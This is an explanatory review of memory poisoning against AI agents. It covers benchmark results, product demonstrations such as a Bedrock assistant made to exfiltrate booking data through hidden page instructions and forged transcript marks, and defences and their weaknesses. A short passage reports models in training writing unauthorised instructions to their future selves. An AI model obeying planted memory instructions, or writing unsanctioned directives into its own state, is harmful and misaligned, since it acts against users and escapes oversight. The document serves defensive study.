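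The researchers connected the same agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, to five memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. Memora stores extracted facts with links to the original session records and can fetch those records along with the facts.

The main measure is the share of all later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted:

share of tasks affected = (share of tasks where the search returned the planted content) × (share of those where the agent acted on it)

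With A-MEM, the search returned planted content in 89.84% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.39% of those. The attack therefore affected 21.0% of later tasks (0.8984 × 0.2339). In another 69% of later tasks, the planted content was in the context but the agent did not follow it.

Yang and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improve the attack text for each memory system. It received a description of how the system stores and retrieves information, tested drafts on made-up tasks in a separate environment, and revised them based on where they failed. It never saw the benchmark's own tasks. Each cell below gives the result before and after this tuning.

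| Memory system | Tasks where search returned planted content | Acted on, when returned | All later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
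| Memora | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.7% → 32.1% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the agent acting on planted content more often, since A-MEM and Memora were already retrieving it in most tasks. Mem0 was the only system that rejected much of the planted text at the writing stage. Some version of the text entered Mem0's store in 61% of runs before tuning and 77% after, compared with at least 95% for the other systems.

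Graphiti did best for a different reason. It almost always kept the planted text in its stored record of the session, but its search returned short facts about how people and things relate, and these often left the instruction out. The low score therefore depends on how the developers chose to query the database. An agent that also searched the raw records could get a worse result from the same database.

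Before tuning, the attack affected 15.3% of Letta's tasks and 16.7% of its runs, which are unusually close. If the damage had been spread evenly, more runs would have had at least one affected task. The instruction probably got into Letta's core memory in a minority of runs and then affected nearly every task in them. In the mixed runs, the attack's effect on the other four systems weakened over time, but more than 30 tasks later its effect on Letta was still about 15%.

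For most of the systems, tuning reduced the text's effect in the session where the agent first read it. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in that session in 23% of runs before tuning and 4% after. A user watching the agent open the document would therefore be less likely to notice anything wrong.

Each memory system's results also depended on the model, even with the same tuned text. When GPT-5.4 mini ran both the agent and its memory, the attack affected 0.3% of later tasks with Graphiti and 49% with Memora. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Letta supplied planted content in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15%.

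### Persistence and propagation

A planted instruction can still appear in an agent's context thirty tasks later because the memory search finds the original entries again (persistence) or because the agent has since written the instruction into other entries, new or old (propagation). For example, if an agent retrieves an instruction to transfer $10, makes the transfer and records it, that record becomes a second entry, which may look like proof that such transfers are normal.

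MemoryDojo separates original planted entries from newer ones by comparing the memory store before and after the session where the attack happens. An entry counts as original if that session created or changed it and it contains the planted content. For each later task in which the search returned planted content, MemoryDojo then checks whether the entries containing it were all original, all newer, or a mixture.

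Before tuning, A-MEM retrieved only original entries in 60% of these tasks, only newer ones in 8%, and both in 32%. After tuning, the figures were 37%, 13% and 50%. Across the five systems, the share of tasks in which at least one newer entry was retrieved rose from 18–40% to 37–63%.

An operator who finds and deletes the original entries at the end of such a run may still leave copies behind. In the tuned A-MEM runs, 63% of the tainted searches had also returned something this deletion would have missed. The agent might act on the remaining copy less often, though, because Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries together make an instruction look like an established rule.

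The benchmark probably understates propagation in agents that store their whole context, because it leaves retrieved memories out of the session record that it passes to the memory writer. The writer therefore cannot copy old entries directly into new ones, and an instruction spreads only if it appears in what the agent does or writes during the task.

### Unrelated work and a fuller memory

The mixed runs tested whether an instruction planted during one kind of task, such as banking, could affect another, such as travel. It sometimes did, except with Graphiti. The attack affected 11–38% of later tasks in its own area and 0–6% of tasks in other areas. Agents retrieved planted content less often in other areas, but the drop in how often they acted on it was larger. With A-MEM, the search still returned planted content in 66% of tasks outside the attack's area, but the agent acted on it in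 only 5% of those, compared with 27% within the area. As in the sleeper study, planted memories had the most effect on tasks where they seemed relevant.

An almost empty store also favours the attacker, because the false entry has little competition. To correct for this, the researchers loaded each memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation, roughly 500 messages, before the mixed tasks began. The share of later tasks affected dropped in every system:

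| Memory system | Tasks affected without prior history | Tasks affected with prior history | Runs affected at least once, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The fall came mainly from less frequent retrieval. A-MEM's search returned planted content in 70% of later tasks without the history and 38% with it, while the agent acted on about 12% of the retrieved content in both cases. Letta went from the worst result to the best. Its developers reserve core memory for key facts, and the agent apparently stopped storing the planted instruction there once it had plenty of genuine facts. Letta's search still returned the instruction in 8% of tasks, but the agent ignored it each time.

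This is the most realistic of the three settings, and the low numbers are encouraging up to a point. A mixed run has about 21 later tasks on average, so Memora's per-task rate of 5.3% means slightly more than one affected task per run, and 45% of runs had at least one. The per-task rate is the better guide to harm from biased restaurant tips, but the per-run rate matters more for unauthorised payments, because a single payment is enough to cause harm.

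The effect of the attack's timing varied by memory system. In the runs with a single area of work, Yang and colleagues also planted the tuned text halfway through, when the store already held entries from earlier tasks. The share of later tasks affected fell from 46% to 7% with Letta and from 44% to 32% with A-MEM, but rose from 21% to 25% with Mem0.

### Why the headline rates can't be compared

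The 99.8%, 50.46% and 21.0% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the attacks became weaker or that the third set of agents was safer. The sleeper study's 99.8% is the share of attempts that put a false memory into the store. MPBench's 50.46% is also a writing rate, averaged over two agents and six kinds of attack. MemoryDojo's 21.0% is the share of all later tasks that the attack affected, including tasks in runs where the agent stored nothing.

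MemoryDojo and MPBench use the names "attack success rate" and "retrieval success rate" for different measures. In MemoryDojo, "attack success rate" refers to behaviour in the session where the agent first reads the hostile text, before memory plays any part, and "retrieval success rate" measures only how often the search returned planted content.

Even after conversion to complete success, the results come from different kinds of later task. The sleeper study and MPBench follow each attack with a related question, while MemoryDojo continues with a varied series of tasks, many with little connection to the attacker's aim. The figures from the first two better reflect the risk from an attacker who can predict what the user will ask next, and MemoryDojo's better reflect the risk from a planted instruction that takes effect only when a relevant task comes up.

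All three studies also use language models to judge at least some of the results. Dash and colleagues compared a sample of the judgments with those of human raters and found agreement. A difference of a few percentage points between systems probably means little.

### Demonstrations on real products

Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, which explains how Claude could score so much higher than in the main experiment. The test covered only the writing stage. It confirms that public products can store such memories, but it is weak evidence of how often an arbitrary attack would succeed.

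Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a complete attack in October 2025. The team built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running AI agents, and turned on its memory feature. In the scenario, an attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link. The linked page contains instructions invisible to a human reader and forged formatting marks that imitate the end of the conversation record. When a model summarises the session after it ends, these marks lead it to treat the attacker's text as part of its own instructions and copy it into the summary.

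Bedrock places the summary in the system instructions of later sessions. When the user returns a few days later to book a trip, the assistant makes the booking as usual. Without showing it in the conversation, the assistant also sends the booking details to the attacker's server by adding them to a web address and opening that address with its page-reading tool.

Unit 42 left Amazon's Guardrails, an optional filter for prompt attacks, switched off. Amazon replied that the filter, together with a built-in check on user input, is enough to stop this particular attack, and Unit 42 agrees that these features can mitigate it. The demonstration shows what a minimally protected agent can do in a scenario the team wrote, but it doesn't provide a success rate.

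The security researcher Johann Rehberger also demonstrated attacks on the persistent memory of ChatGPT in 2024 and of Gemini in 2025. Dash and colleagues list the Gemini and Bedrock cases among "real-world incidents". "Demonstrations on real products" would be more accurate, since both were tests by researchers.

False instructions can also enter an agent's stored state without an outside attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries used to continue a long task in a fresh context, according to *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026).

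### Attempts in the wild

The best evidence of attempts to plant memories outside research concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant promotional messages in an assistant's memory. The companies spanned more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. All were real businesses, and Microsoft found no criminals among them.

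The usual method is a button on a web page that offers to summarise the article with AI. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contains both the summary request and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. Some prompts also contained whole passages of marketing copy. Website owners don't need to write the prompts or buttons themselves, because free software adds them. Its makers advertise it as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

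This route has an advantage over hiding text in a document because the prompt reaches the assistant as the user's own message. A rule against taking memory instructions from outside content would therefore not obviously apply. The user did click the button, but without agreeing to the second half of the request.

Microsoft counted attempts, not how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the message or how many later recommendations changed. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. The warning that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised" is fair, but the data can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

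In the sleeper study, false preferences for a product or brand affected an average of 41.5% of later conversations once they were in context, even though half of those conversations were on unrelated subjects. That was the highest average of the five kinds of false preference or belief tested. This laboratory result is some evidence that if one of these promotional messages gets into an assistant's memory, it is likely to influence advice on the products concerned.

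### Proven harm

Neither Microsoft nor Unit 42 identifies a user who lost money or data, or took bad advice, because of a planted memory. Proving such a case would require a record of the false entry, its origin and the later action it caused.

Few victims would have any of that. In Unit 42's demonstration, the user got the trip they asked for, and in MemoryDojo's runs with prior history, the agents completed nearly as many of their legitimate tasks with the planted text as without it. A skewed recommendation is even harder to detect, because the user never sees the answer the assistant would otherwise have given. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that there are none, but it does mean nobody can yet estimate how often the harm occurs outside the laboratory.

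## Do filters keep false memories out?

Filters stop many planted memories, but they work better against text that reads like a command than against plausible false statements. A filter can check content before the agent writes it to memory, when a search retrieves it, or just before the agent acts on it. Most published tests used fixed attacks, but an attacker who adapts the text to the defence can succeed much more often. In one test, adapting the attacks raised the share that got past a defence from 6% to 65%.

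### Before writing: prompt-injection detectors

The easiest filters for developers to add are prompt-injection detectors, which scan incoming text for hidden instructions. Dash and colleagues tested four on fixed attacks from MPBench and on harmless inputs, then adapted three of the detectors to memory poisoning and retested them.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Attacks caught after adaptation | False alarms after adaptation |
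|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 47.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | – | – |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 61.0% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 61.6% | 2.7% |

Adapting the filters had mixed results. PIGuard's detection rate for attacks without an obvious command rose from 18% to 47%, but it became slightly worse at catching other attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model, got worse overall.

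These detectors look for instructions, so they can miss a false memory written as a statement of fact. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) wrote a direct and a polite version of 16 email and calendar attacks. In one attack, the direct version told the assistant to copy an outside address on client mail, and the polite version introduced the owner of that address as a new colleague who handles records. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4 mini, caught 85% of the direct versions and 6% of the polite ones. DataFilter caught no attacks in either version. More training is unlikely to close this gap, because a detector can't tell from the email whether the colleague exists.

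### Before writing: warnings to the model

Pulipaka and colleagues instead changed the instructions of the assistants that write the memories. A simple warning not to form memories from outside content cut Gemini's rate of storing false preferences and beliefs from 88.6% to zero, but cut GPT-5.5's only from 99.8% to 94.6%. An automatic search for better wording lowered the rate to 6.2% or less for all six models.

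The researchers then ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker could search for new text to get past the improved warning. The rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi, from 0.4% to 25.2% for DeepSeek and from 1.2% to 15.2% for GPT-5.5. It stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini. Another defence combined the simple warning with markers around all outside text. It kept four models below 4% under both attacks, but DeepSeek still stored 68% of the false memories under the original attack and 56% under the adaptive one. Because the original attack did better against DeepSeek, the adaptive search evidently missed some stronger attacks, so its results are a minimum estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

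With the warnings, all the models still saved what users directly asked them to save. That test doesn't show whether they would also save useful facts from documents, such as a changed meeting time in an email.

### Before writing: rules about what to store

A write policy judges each proposed memory instead of the incoming text. Torres and colleagues built three such policies into a defence called AM-Sentry. The first has a model decide whether the memory would be useful. In the second, the model scores four properties between 0 and 1: how identifiable the origin is (o), how reliable the information is (r), how close its type is to an instruction (t) and how useful it would be (u). A program then calculates

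usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t(1 − o)

and admits the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. Suppose a stranger emails Alice's assistant. An untrusted email has o = 0.2. If the email contains an instruction, t = 1 and vulnerability is 0.8, so the policy rejects it. If it states a false door code as a fact, t = 0 and vulnerability is zero whoever sent it. A judge that considers door codes essential sets u = 1, which gives a usefulness of at least 0.6 even with no trust in the sender. The policy admits the false code.

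The third policy is a stricter checklist of seven items. It rejects anything that the first judge rates as likely to cause harm, and a second judge checks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. The second policy still admitted at least 70% of the polite attacks with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini as judges. The third admitted 15% on average with GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek and Gemini, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

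Torres and colleagues also added a screen that checks memories again at retrieval. With the strictest policy and this screen, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour on the three larger models, and 20% did on Llama. Without a defence, the average was about 60%. Most agents lost little useful memory in a simulated week of 32 emails and calendar events. A-MEM's accuracy scores for its answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with most models. ExpeL, an agent that learns from past attempts, lost more as the policies became stricter. Under the simplest policy, Llama blocked legitimate and hostile memories alike. The attackers did not adapt to the defence, so these results are probably optimistic.

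### At retrieval: comparing memories with each other

Checking entries one at a time misses claims split across several records and harm that depends on what the user later asks. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore waits until a request arrives and compares the memories that the search returns. For each memory, the model writes out how it would reason from that memory to an answer. The program reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of linked concepts, measures how far it differs from the others and drops memories whose chains differ too much. It keeps the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" to check future plans against.

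Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison on a hospital-records agent running GPT-4o-mini. When a model audited memory entries one by one, the complete attack still succeeded 100% of the time. A-MemGuard reduced that rate to 36% with one search method and 13% with another. The "over 95%" reduction in the paper's abstract fits the retrieval stage, where success fell from 100% to 2%. A-MemGuard also reduced the complete success rate of a version of MINJA from 67% to 26%. With the defence in place, the hospital agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 83% to 71% in one set-up, though accuracy on general questions rose.

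A-MemGuard takes the later question into account, but each line of reasoning starts from only one memory, so it could still miss a claim split over several. The method also relies on most retrieved memories being genuine. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, defeated it by planting forged records of the agent's own past decisions, then adding more that cited the first ones as precedent, until the forgeries were the majority. With a single record there is no majority, so the version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark, has to skip the comparison. Torres and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit stores of plain facts, which have no lines of reasoning to compare. If Alice changes her door code, the true new entry will also conflict with the older ones.

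Checking a fact several times helps only if the checks are independent. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a write filter that queries a model several times about a proposed fact and stores it only if the average support is high enough. This may remove the model's random mistakes, but a model that has read a false email is likely to give the same wrong answer each time. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) proposes weighing how far observations depend on each other and looking for counterevidence. This reduced false entries in the paper's internal tests, but human reviewers still found the automatic decisions unreliable. Agreement can even be a warning sign. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, look for coordinated entries in the metadata of retrieved memories.

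### At retrieval: predicting what a memory will do

In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict whether a lesson from an agent's past work will cause harm if the agent uses it. To produce the training labels, they run the agent twice from the same starting point, once with the lesson and once with a version whose advice they have neutralised. If an attack succeeds only with the original, they label the lesson an attack risk. If the legitimate task succeeds only with the neutral version, they label it a risk to the task. The network predicts both labels from the lesson, its history and the current task. When the agent retrieves a risky lesson, a language model rewrites it and the network scores the new version. If the risk is still too high after a set number of rewrites, the agent doesn't receive the lesson.

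The table shows results for a version of the sleeper attack tested on MemoryArena, one of three sets of agent tasks. The times are averages from a separate measurement.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 18.5% | 0 s |
| PIGuard | 63.8% | 25.7% | 0.7 s |
| OWASP Agent Memory Guard | 55.6% | 29.7% | 1.7 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor, with rewriting | 39.2% | 45.1% | 24.3 s |
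| A-MemGuard | 20.3% | 54.9% | 13.2 s |
| ExpGuard | 17.5% | 61.2% | 9.7 s |

ExpGuard had the best results in all nine combinations of attack and task set, but 9–27% of attacks still succeeded. The researchers fitted the attacks to the tasks but did not tune them against ExpGuard.

With the risk threshold set to zero, the agent received no retrieved lessons and no attack succeeded, but it completed only 11–13% of its tasks. The best settings raised completion to 64–67% but let 13–19% of attacks succeed. At the loosest setting, 57–69% of attacks succeeded.

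### Before action: checking the plan

A check just before the agent acts can inspect its plan, such as an email and its recipient, and stop a harmful action without identifying the memory behind it. A-MemGuard compares the plan with its stored lessons and has the model revise any plan that resembles one. In a test on the hospital agent with a small Llama model, removing the lessons raised attack success only from 36% to 41%, while removing the comparison of memories as well raised it to 71%. Removing the lessons had a larger effect on ordinary tasks, where accuracy fell from 64% to 38%. Retrieving eight lessons instead of four also lowered accuracy, to 47%.

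A false fact can produce a plan that looks normal. If Alice's assistant sends a courier the wrong door code, the message has the same recipient and purpose as a correct one. A biased product recommendation may involve no tool call for the program to check.

### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate filter gives mostly false alarms if poisoned writes are rare. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent makes 100,000 writes and one in 1,000 is poisoned. A filter that detects 95% of poisoned writes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would flag 95 poisoned writes and 1,998 harmless ones.

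- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

That is about 21 false alarms for each true one. If the agent discards everything flagged, it loses nearly 2,000 good memories and still stores five poisoned ones. A person reviewing the alarms would have to read 2,093 entries to find 95 poisoned ones.

Benchmarks understate the share of alarms that would be false in real use, because they contain a much higher proportion of poisoned content. In ExpGuard's detection tests, roughly 7–16% of the lessons were risky. ExpGuard caught 69–76% of them at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless lessons. At those rates, if only one lesson in 1,000 were risky, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

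Small tests of false alarms have a similar weakness. Karamchandani and colleagues built a write filter, SENTINEL, that reduced their attack's success rate to as low as 0% and flagged none of 326 harmless records. However, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.9% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. They left testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the filter to future work.

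### Asking the user to approve writes

Users have information that no filter has, such as whether Alice changed her door code. *memorywire* (2026) describes a system that shows a reviewer how a proposed change would alter the current memory, and saves the change only if the reviewer approves. The system can also require approval for merging or forgetting memories.

Approving every memory write would take a lot of the user's attention. The small model that Ameur and colleagues tested wrote between seven and eight memories per session. People who face that many requests, nearly all harmless, will probably start approving them without reading. Asking only about suspicious writes is easier on the user, but plausible false facts are then saved without the user's approval.

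An attacker can also exploit the approval itself. In the MPBench attacks that wait for the user to agree to something, a "yes" to an unrelated question can trigger the write. An approval step therefore has to show the exact text to be stored and its source, and accept only an answer to that request. Even then, users may not know whether a claim about a supplier or a software setting is true, and if a claim is split over several records, each one will look harmless.

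### Filtering as one layer

The best argument for filters is that several unreliable ones can work well together. An attack has to get through writing, retrieval and use, so three checks that each stop half of the remaining attacks would let through one in eight. This assumes that the checks miss different attacks. Two models that both look for commands will tend to miss the same attack in a politely worded email, so a second check helps most when it uses different information, such as the entry's origin or the agent's planned action.

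Simple filters are also fast. SENTINEL takes less than a thousandth of a second per write. Even a detector that catches only obvious commands forces attackers to put more work into their text. The developer of OWASP Agent Memory Guard, an open-source filter, calls its rule-based detectors "a first layer" in Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. Attackers can read its published rules and get around some of them by encoding sensitive data differently. The project plans to test the filter against attackers who do this.

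Other layers can limit the damage without recognising the attack, for example by restricting where an agent may send private data (information-flow control). Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested four defences inspired by basic security principles in *Trojan Hippo Bench*. In the attack, a planted memory is triggered when the user discusses a subject such as money or health, and makes the agent email the user's message to the attacker. Although the attacker tuned the text against each defence, the defences cut the success rate from as high as 85–100% to 0–5% in most set-ups. The strictest defence stopped every attack, but the loss of usefulness varied widely and was prohibitive for some tasks. A rule about where data may go wouldn't stop a false brand preference from changing the advice Alice receives, so checks on whether a memory is believable are still necessary.

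## Can an agent's memory be audited?

An agent's memory can be audited only in part, because "audit" covers three jobs. A contents audit establishes what the agent has stored, a provenance audit establishes where each entry came from and how the agent made it, and an influence audit establishes which entries changed what the agent did. Suppose Alice's assistant sends a courier the wrong door code. A contents audit would find the false code in the store, a provenance audit would trace it to a stranger's email, and an influence audit would show whether the courier would have received the right code without that entry.

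*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. An audit therefore needs separate evidence of influence and of support.

### What a memory page shows and leaves out

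Assistants save most memories without an explicit request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found no such request behind 96% of 2,050 ChatGPT memories, although its keyword search would miss unusually worded requests. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic. The memory page is therefore the first place a user could learn that most of these entries exist.

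In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) checked how complete those pages are. In June and July 2026, they used free accounts to tell five assistants about two invented people, in ordinary conversations that never asked the assistant to remember anything. Each person had 83 personal details with rare values, so a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. They then deleted the chats, kept the persistent memory and looked for the details in three ways. The table shows the share of the 83 details they found each way. Some values are calculated from differences and averages reported in the paper.

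| Assistant | Memory page | "What do you remember about me?" | A question about each detail | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |

The paper reports a gap of about 20% between the pages and the specific questions, meaning percentage points. The relative gap is larger, because on average the pages showed only about half as many details as the questions did.

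Some of the difference may come from remnants of the deleted chats rather than hidden memory entries, and an outsider can't tell which the assistant used. Two invented people are also a small sample, and the products change quickly. But OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary does not necessarily include every detail or source that the memory feature can draw on.

A full list of stored memories is a more reliable check than questioning the assistant. When Jarin and colleagues asked Copilot directly for one user's birth date, it responded that it didn't have the date, but it revealed it after a more manipulative prompt. A user would also have to know which questions to ask, which is hard if somebody else planted a false entry.

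Memory pages also lack a history. As *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out, users see what a store contains at one moment, but not what the assistant discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. If a false door code entered the memory of Alice's assistant on Monday and a rewrite removed it on Friday, the page would not help her explain Thursday's message to the courier.

### Following a memory back to its source

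An operator with database access can list every record, but can't tell from the text "Alice's door code is 51830" whether Alice or a stranger supplied the number. Working that out afterwards is unreliable, so provenance tracking has to start when the agent reads the source.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) describes a system that labels each source, carries the label over to anything the model writes from that source, signs the result and checks the label before a sensitive action.

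The label depends on who could have written the text. Text that Alice types is trusted. Web pages, third-party documents and messages from agents outside the operator's control are external. Results from tools that the operator has checked fall in between, because a checked tool can still return an attacker's text.

When the model writes a summary, the system records which earlier entries were in its context. It gives each link a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much that entry influenced the summary. Trust runs from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so higher numbers are worse. A new memory c takes the worst value among the parents p whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

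trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Suppose a stranger's email (3) has a weight of 0.6 in a summary, Alice's own message (0) has a weight of 0.9, and τ is 0.3. The summary gets a 3. Later rewrites inherit the 3 as long as every link stays above τ. The simplest method is to give everything in the context a weight of 1. Alternatively, a second language model can estimate each entry's influence. The choice of parents matters even more for erasure.

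A label can't be trusted if an attacker can edit it, so MemLineage signs each record, including its label and list of parents, with the writer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record hasn't changed since the writer signed it. The system also adds a fingerprint of each record to an append-only log, where changing an old line alters a checksum for the whole log. Deleting a record adds a marker to the log but leaves the original fingerprint in place, which helps auditors but means a trace of the record remains after erasure.

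The signature proves only who wrote the record. If Alice's assistant summarises the stranger's email, the assistant signs the summary, and its signature is valid even though the content came from the stranger. The label therefore has to carry over from the email to the summary.

Before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an outgoing email, a gate outside the model checks the labels on the memories that supplied the action's details. The operator can set the gate to refuse the action, ask the user, or remove the untrusted memories and let the agent try again. The gate can also replace a suspicious value with one from an authorised source. For example, the recipient of a bank transfer may come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from a to-do item in an external document. The agent can still use untrusted memories to answer ordinary questions.

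### What MemLineage's zero means

Ouyang and Hou tested the system on three modelled attacks:

| Defence | Planted records with a trigger | Poisoned experience under the agent's own name | Hostile source that the agent itself summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Signatures only | blocked | succeeds | succeeds |
| MemLineage | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Ouyang and Hou correctly report this as zero attack success, but each cell is only one scripted scenario with no language model in it. The script fixes the attacker's text, the agent's behaviour and the record of what the summary came from, and every link has a weight of 1. Under those conditions, the trust rule guarantees that the label reaches the summary. The test therefore shows that the software applies its rule correctly, not how often real attacks would get through. They ran it 1,000 times with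 identical results, which confirms that the test is deterministic but adds no evidence about other attacks.

Their tests with live models are more informative, though small. In one, the agent saved a summary of an external document to memory, and the summary could prompt it to send an email in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage neither model sent it, but with so few trials the true rates could still be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4 mini.

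Another test used six banking tasks and an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The attack succeeded on all six without a defence and on none with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six legitimate tasks when the gate simply refused, and four when the gate substituted authorised values. The benchmark specified which bills the gate should trust, but a real bank assistant would need a reliable way to identify them.

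Ouyang and Hou also describe three ways past the default settings:

- The agent writes a summary without recording the hostile text as a parent.
- The hostile text is a recorded parent, but its weight is too low. With τ at 0.3, a weight of 0.2 is enough to lose the label.
- The text passes through many summaries, and the judging model becomes less sure of the connection each time. If the weights start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% per step, they run 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22. At the fifth step the label disappears.

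In all three cases, the system treats the memory as trusted because it counts no untrusted parent. An operator who chose τ by testing single summaries would miss the problem with long chains. Stricter settings close these gaps but have drawbacks. One of them blocks any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parents, even if the memory is an instruction Alice stored herself.

### Labels that end with the session

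Checking labels before an action is a form of information-flow control, an idea from 1970s computer security. An integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. Alice's real door code has high integrity but is confidential, so a policy might let the assistant send it only to a courier she has named. A code from a stranger's email has low integrity, so the same policy could keep it out of the message.

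FIDES (Costa et al., 2025) tracks both kinds of label through a series of tool calls and blocks any call that would break the policy. Wang et al.'s survey groups it with CaMeL, another defence that tracks untrusted data through an agent's work.

Labels can protect stored memory only while they last, and according to Ouyang and Hou, FIDES discards them at the end of each run. If the assistant saves the stranger's code on Monday, Thursday's run loads it as plain text, and a policy that would have blocked it on Monday has no label to check. Storing the label with the memory solves this, which an operator could do by running FIDES on top of MemLineage. The stored label also needs a signature. Ouyang and Hou criticise NeuroTaint, which tracks untrusted influence across sessions, because anyone who can write to its memory store could relabel the entries.

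### A genuine source can be false or out of date

Alice could mistype her own door code, leaving the agent with a memory that is trusted, correctly signed and wrong. A correct code could also stop working days later because the building has changed its locks.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) studies the second problem in teams of agents. In its example, an agent saves a travel plan and then leaves the team temporarily. While it is away, the other agents switch to a different hotel, and the railway changes the train time. The saved plan is relevant, matches its source and was accurate when saved, but acting on it would be a mistake. The paper notes that an item's receipt can be authentic when the item is out of date, or unverified when it is current.

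TRACE lets the returning agent use a memory only if the agent is authorised to see it and the memory is still in force, applies to the current task and has a source record. Xiong and colleagues state that a source record does not guarantee that the memory is true.

Deciding whether a memory still applies is the hard part. Sometimes a later record directly replaces an earlier one, but sometimes the change is only implied. For example, a new destination makes an earlier train recommendation useless even if nobody mentions the train again. TRACE first looks for later events that might invalidate a memory, then verifies each candidate in a separate step.

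TRACE scored 52.3% with a Qwen model, 88.8% with Gemini and 54.4% with DeepSeek on STALE Type II, a test of implied changes. The best scores from other methods in that comparison were 30.0%, 70.3% and 26.9%. Removing TRACE's check for implied changes lowered the Qwen score by 25.8 points. TRACE had no consistent advantage where replacements were explicit. CUPMem, another method, updates the stored state as new information arrives. It scored higher than TRACE on a smaller set of cases (80.6% against 58.9%) but used four times as many tokens.

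These tests cover memories that later events overtook. A source that was false from the start, with nothing later to contradict it, would pass.

### Missing records and labels that spread

A provenance audit is only as reliable as its log, and tools can bypass the log in two ways. If a script edits the memory files directly, the new entry has no valid signature and MemLineage discards it. A worse failure occurs if a tool fetches a web page without registering it and the model then summarises the page. The summary has a valid signature but no recorded parents, so MemLineage treats it as trusted by default.

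Few systems are built to withstand tampering with the log itself. The survey by Wang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-evident records, and none of the benchmarks in its catalogue tested a complete provenance chain. The survey covers a curated selection of work, so there may be exceptions.

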